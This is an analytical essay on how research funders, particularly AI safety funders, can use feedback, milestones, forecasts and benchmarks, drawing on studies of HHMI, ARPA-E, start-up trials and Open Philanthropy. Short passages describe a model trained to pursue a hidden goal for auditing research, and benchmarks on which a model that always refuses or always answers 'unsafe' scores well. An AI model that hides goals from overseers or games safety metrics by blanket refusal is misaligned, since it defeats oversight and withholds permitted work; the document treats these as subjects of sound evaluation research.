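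Testing whether ratings predict success takes longer, and a funder has to track the applicants it rejects as well as those it funds. Some rejected applicants will get money elsewhere, and their results will show whether the funder was right to refuse them. Where a funder can't decide between similar applicants, it could choose by lottery and follow both groups. Since only chance would determine who got the grant, any consistent difference in what the groups achieved would be due to the grant.

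## Whether early feedback and milestones improve results

After choosing a team, a funder has to decide how soon to look at the results and what to do if they are bad. Karnofsky at first believed that people rarely do much good without frequent correction from outside, and his reading about Bell Labs and Jeremy Bentham only partly changed his mind. But some scientists complain that funders who want results every year get safe, minor work, because nobody can promise a discovery within a year.

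Both complaints can be right, because "feedback" can mean either learning that the work is going badly or losing funding because of it. A team may need that information early and still do worse work if it fears losing its funding.

### Scientists with more time

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports biologists for long periods and lets them change direction. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won a prize early in their careers and depended on NIH grants. The economists gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records suggested they were likely Howard Hughes appointees, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

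Economists estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment led to 39% more papers, and to 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. The appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before. The economists saw the flops as a sign of riskier research, but anyone who publishes more papers should expect more flops. The appointees' choice of subjects is better evidence of risk-taking. They changed topics more after their appointment, and a wider range of journals cited them.

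People still use this result to argue for new kinds of funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* cites it in support of X-Labs, a new US government research programme.

The 96% is probably too high, however, because the institute did not choose its scientists at random. According to the science blog Nintil, the scientists already had about 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment. By the end of their careers the ratio had risen modestly, to about 2.65, although career totals include the earlier papers. The economists could adjust for publications and grants, but not for what the institute's judges learned from interviewing the candidates.

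The appointees also got generous funding and prestige, and either might explain some of their success. The economists described the typical NIH grant as lasting three years. According to Nintil, fewer than 10% of NIH's main grants were that short even in 2011, so the study compares the institute with an older NIH that gave shorter grants.

In its first review of its scientists, the institute was lenient and looked mainly for new projects with uncertain results, while the second review depended much more on achievement. The institute renewed funding for more than 80% of appointees and gave the rest two years of money to wind down. The scientists also got plenty of feedback from their own work, since a biologist often learns within weeks that an experiment has failed. The study supports being patient with scientists who have already had a big success, but it provides little evidence about groups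 that have neither such a success nor experiments that would reveal their mistakes.

### Manso's theory

One of the three economists, Manso, had a theory of why patience might work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one that may turn out to be better.

Suppose a research team's familiar method succeeds in 50% of years. A new method has an even chance of being good, in which case it succeeds in 80% of years, and otherwise it never succeeds. The new method therefore has only a 40% chance of success in the first year. But if it succeeds, the team knows it is good and can keep using it, and if it fails, the team can go back to the familiar method. The team can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 successes over the two years, slightly more than the 1.00 it would get by using the familiar method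 in both.

In general, the new method is worth trying if its chance of success in the first year is at least

p / (1 + q − p)

where p is the familiar method's chance of success and q is the new method's chance once it has succeeded. Here that is 0.5 / 1.3, or about 38%.

The answer changes if the funder stops paying after a bad first year.

| Funder's rule after a failed first year | Expected successes, familiar method | Expected successes, new method first |
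|---|---|---|
| Keep paying | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Stop paying | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Under the stricter rule, a team that wants as many successes as possible will choose the familiar method, so the funder will never find out whether the new method is good. Manso concludes that a funder that wants exploration should tolerate, or even reward, early failure and pay well for later success. The funder also has to commit to this in advance, because it will be tempted to stop paying once a project has failed.

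Under this theory, a funder that can judge early results better than the team can still has to tell the team what it knows, because otherwise the team will not know when to give up on the new method. Manso adds that this feedback should carry no punishment. He is less definite about ending projects early, because the threat of losing funding discourages both new methods and laziness, and either effect may be larger.

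Promising to tolerate failure may not be enough. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. Its managers told it to aim for a failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. A small AI safety group with one large funder could easily behave the same way, even if its grant agreement allows for failure.

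The theory is hard to apply to AI safety because it assumes that somebody will eventually recognise success. A funder can forgive a bad first year in a project to find flaws in current models, because by the third year it will be clear whether the team has found any. If a group is developing a theory about machines that do not exist yet, the funder may know no more after the third year than after the first, and could go on forgiving failure indefinitely.

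### Tests with people, companies and energy research

Manso also tested his theory in a laboratory, where participants chose a location for a simulated business. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, by Ederer and Manso, found that participants did best when early failures did not reduce their pay and later success increased it. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 60% of those on a fixed wage finished in the best location, compared with 40% of those paid by performance throughout. The task took one session and had a best answer that participants could find, so the experiment is a better test of how people respond to incentives than of how to fund research.

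Evidence for early testing comes from *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024), which reports four randomised trials with 759 firms, mostly start-ups, in Milan, Turin and London. Half of the founders were taught to state a theory of why their business should work, derive predictions from it and test them. These founders were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and did so sooner. They were also more likely to make exactly one major change of plan and less likely to make more than two.

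Their firms earned about €7,000 more on average. The result is fragile because many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and only one of the four trials showed a clear effect on revenue by itself. Nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have earned. But these founders were testing their own ideas for their own benefit, and no funder was threatening to withdraw their money, so the trials fit Manso's distinction between information and punishment quite well.

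Some funders cut projects off and still seem to get bold work. ARPA-E, a US government agency for high-risk energy research, lets its staff shorten, extend or cancel projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff made such changes often, and more in response to poor performance than to good. In a separate study, Goldstein and Kearney found that the agency's directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and that these choices did not noticeably harm short-term performance. The agency took risks when it chose projects and became stricter afterwards. Neither study had a comparison group of similar projects that the staff left alone, so they cannot show that the strictness helped.

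Nintil discusses a mathematical model that favours an even tougher policy, in which a funder starts many projects and quickly drops any that do not look promising. Nintil objects that the model treats the projects as fixed, when scientists propose what they think will survive. Nobody will propose a slow project to a funder known to drop them.

None of these studies measures how often projects without early feedback fail, so Karnofsky's original suspicion remains untested. For AI safety, the studies are most useful for deciding when to ask for evidence and when to consider cutting funding. A funder can ask for evidence early and often while promising not to cut the budget before a date by which a good project should have produced something.

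### When money depends on a measure

A measure can stop being informative once people's income depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Before funders count papers, a group that publishes many of them usually does a lot of research. Once funders pay by the paper, a group can split one good result into three thin papers, and careful groups that refuse to do this will look unproductive.

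The damage from padding depends on how much the amount of padding differs between groups. Suppose quality and luck contribute equally to the variation in how many papers groups publish. The correlation between quality and the number of papers is then 0.71. If every group adds five worthless papers, the correlation does not change. If some groups add many and others none, so that padding causes twice as much variation as quality does, the correlation falls to 0.5.

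A campaign group can inflate its media mentions by saying something outrageous, while one that quietly persuades a minister may get no coverage. A training programme that has to report how many graduates found jobs in AI safety has a reason to admit people who would have found those jobs anyway. It might then report excellent figures while adding hardly anyone to the field.

Funders can reduce these problems by asking for a group's two best papers instead of its total number of papers, and by sometimes checking things they did not announce. A training programme could also track the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 80% of its graduates and 60% of those applicants end up working in AI safety, the programme has probably added about 20 people for every 100 it trained, not 80.

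AI has made paper counts even less useful. In December 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers who had apparently begun to write with language models then posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. Among the papers that AI had probably helped to write, those with more complex prose were less likely to appear in a journal, so polished writing was no longer a sign of quality. Some of these researchers may have been about to publish more anyway, and the study was not about AI safety.

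The number of papers a team publishes becomes weaker evidence of its ability if AI tools let many more weak teams publish as much as strong ones. Suppose that 60% of strong teams and 20% of weak ones could once publish five papers in a year. A funder who initially thought a team was equally likely to be strong or weak would then be 75% confident that it was strong if it had published five papers. If AI tools raise those figures to 90% and 70%, the same five papers justify only 56% confidence. To judge the staff's ability, a funder could spend an hour asking them to defend one paper and explain what they tried that did not work.

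### What safety benchmarks measure

AI safety researchers often measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, a team based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, examined whether higher scores on safety benchmarks meant safer models or just more capable ones. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

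Many of the correlations with capability were high, including 0.79 and 0.62 for two common alignment tests, which measure how highly people or other models rate a model's answers. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these alignment tests behaved much like more capability tests. A company could have trained a larger model and called the higher scores progress on safety. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted developers of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability, but warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

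In a later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and also found problems. Safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, had more in common with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

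*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. One of them, R-Judge, tests how well models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, and the scoring method gives a model that answers "unsafe" every time a main score of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A funder who had set 0.65 as a milestone might have paid for a model that labels every record unsafe.

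Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, one of the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, got the best safety score. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them, and the main score does not distinguish between the two.

Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a wrong conclusion from a small sample. With seven models, they found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which suggested that models good at one kind of safety were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Mistakes of this kind are probably common, because few researchers check for them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

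Many safety benchmarks are also unrealistic. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% test a single exchange with the model, whereas real systems often work through many steps.

A funder can still use benchmarks in milestones if it takes some precautions. The team's model should have to beat other models of similar ability on at least two tests of the same property. The team should also report how a trivial strategy, such as always refusing, would score. Ideally, somebody outside the team would choose one of the tests after the work is finished.

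### Where feedback has become faster

Groups that test AI models now learn fairly quickly whether anybody wants their work. OpenAI, for example, called Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack. AgentHarm runs on Inspect, free testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute, so its designers can see that a government supports their test. But adoption alone isn't enough to show that a test works, since companies have widely adopted BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), which may not measure what its name suggests.

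Some alignment research now produces results that researchers can score. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. A group can get an answer from an experiment like this within days and repeat it with another method. But the researchers planted this goal themselves, and a goal that arises by accident in a more capable model might be much harder to find.

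Training programmes have the longest series of results. MATS, for example, could follow several years of graduates and compare them with the applicants it nearly admitted.

Groups that work on theories of alignment or advise companies or governments in confidence still get very little feedback. MIRI can count the politicians who support its proposed international agreement, but it can't find out whether the agreement would hold. All of these groups can ask experts to criticise their plans, and the theorists can test parts of their ideas on today's models. A funder should treat these checks as evidence about the quality of the work, since they can't show that the mission is succeeding.

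### How well a funder predicts its own grants

Setting a milestone involves a forecast, because the funder has to decide how likely a good team is to reach it. Open Philanthropy has an unusually large record of such forecasts. Its staff can add predictions to the write-up of each grant, such as a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Of the 1,345 that were due, they had marked 743 as true or false.

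The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A forecaster who was 68% confident in every answer, and right 68% of the time, would score about the same. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, although on different questions. In about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's programme areas, the forecasts were no better than always answering 50%.

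The staff's main strength was calibration, since events they considered 30% or 60% likely happened about that often. They were weaker at telling which events would happen and which would not. Prieto suggests doing this well takes research, and the staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

Staff forecasts were well calibrated except when staff were nearly certain. Events they thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such forecasts, but if each event had really had a 95% chance, the probability of three or more failures would have been less than 1%.

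These figures may overstate how well the staff predict, because the person who made a forecast usually scored it too. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, many because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. Some forecasts were about Open Philanthropy's own opinions, such as whether it would want to renew a grant. The forecasts also covered every cause it funded, including vaccines and hen welfare, so they do not show how well its AI safety staff predict.

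Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016 and refers readers to the 2022 review. The funder does not seem to have published a newer one. GiveWell has since analysed its own forecasts and concluded that it and the organisations it works with often underestimate how long things will take.

Funders should therefore expect good teams to miss some milestones. Suppose a grant has five independent milestones, and a good team has a 70% chance of reaching each one on time. The team has only a 17% chance of reaching all five, so a funder who insists on all five will cut off about five in six such teams. The same team has a 16% chance of reaching two or fewer, so funders should ask questions before refusing further support, even after a result that bad.

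It would help if the funder wrote down the probability of reaching each milestone when making the grant, and had someone other than the grantmaker decide later whether the team reached it. The funder should also record late results separately from those that never came. If most of its grantees are late, its deadlines are probably too short, and a team that delivers in March what it promised for December may be doing well.
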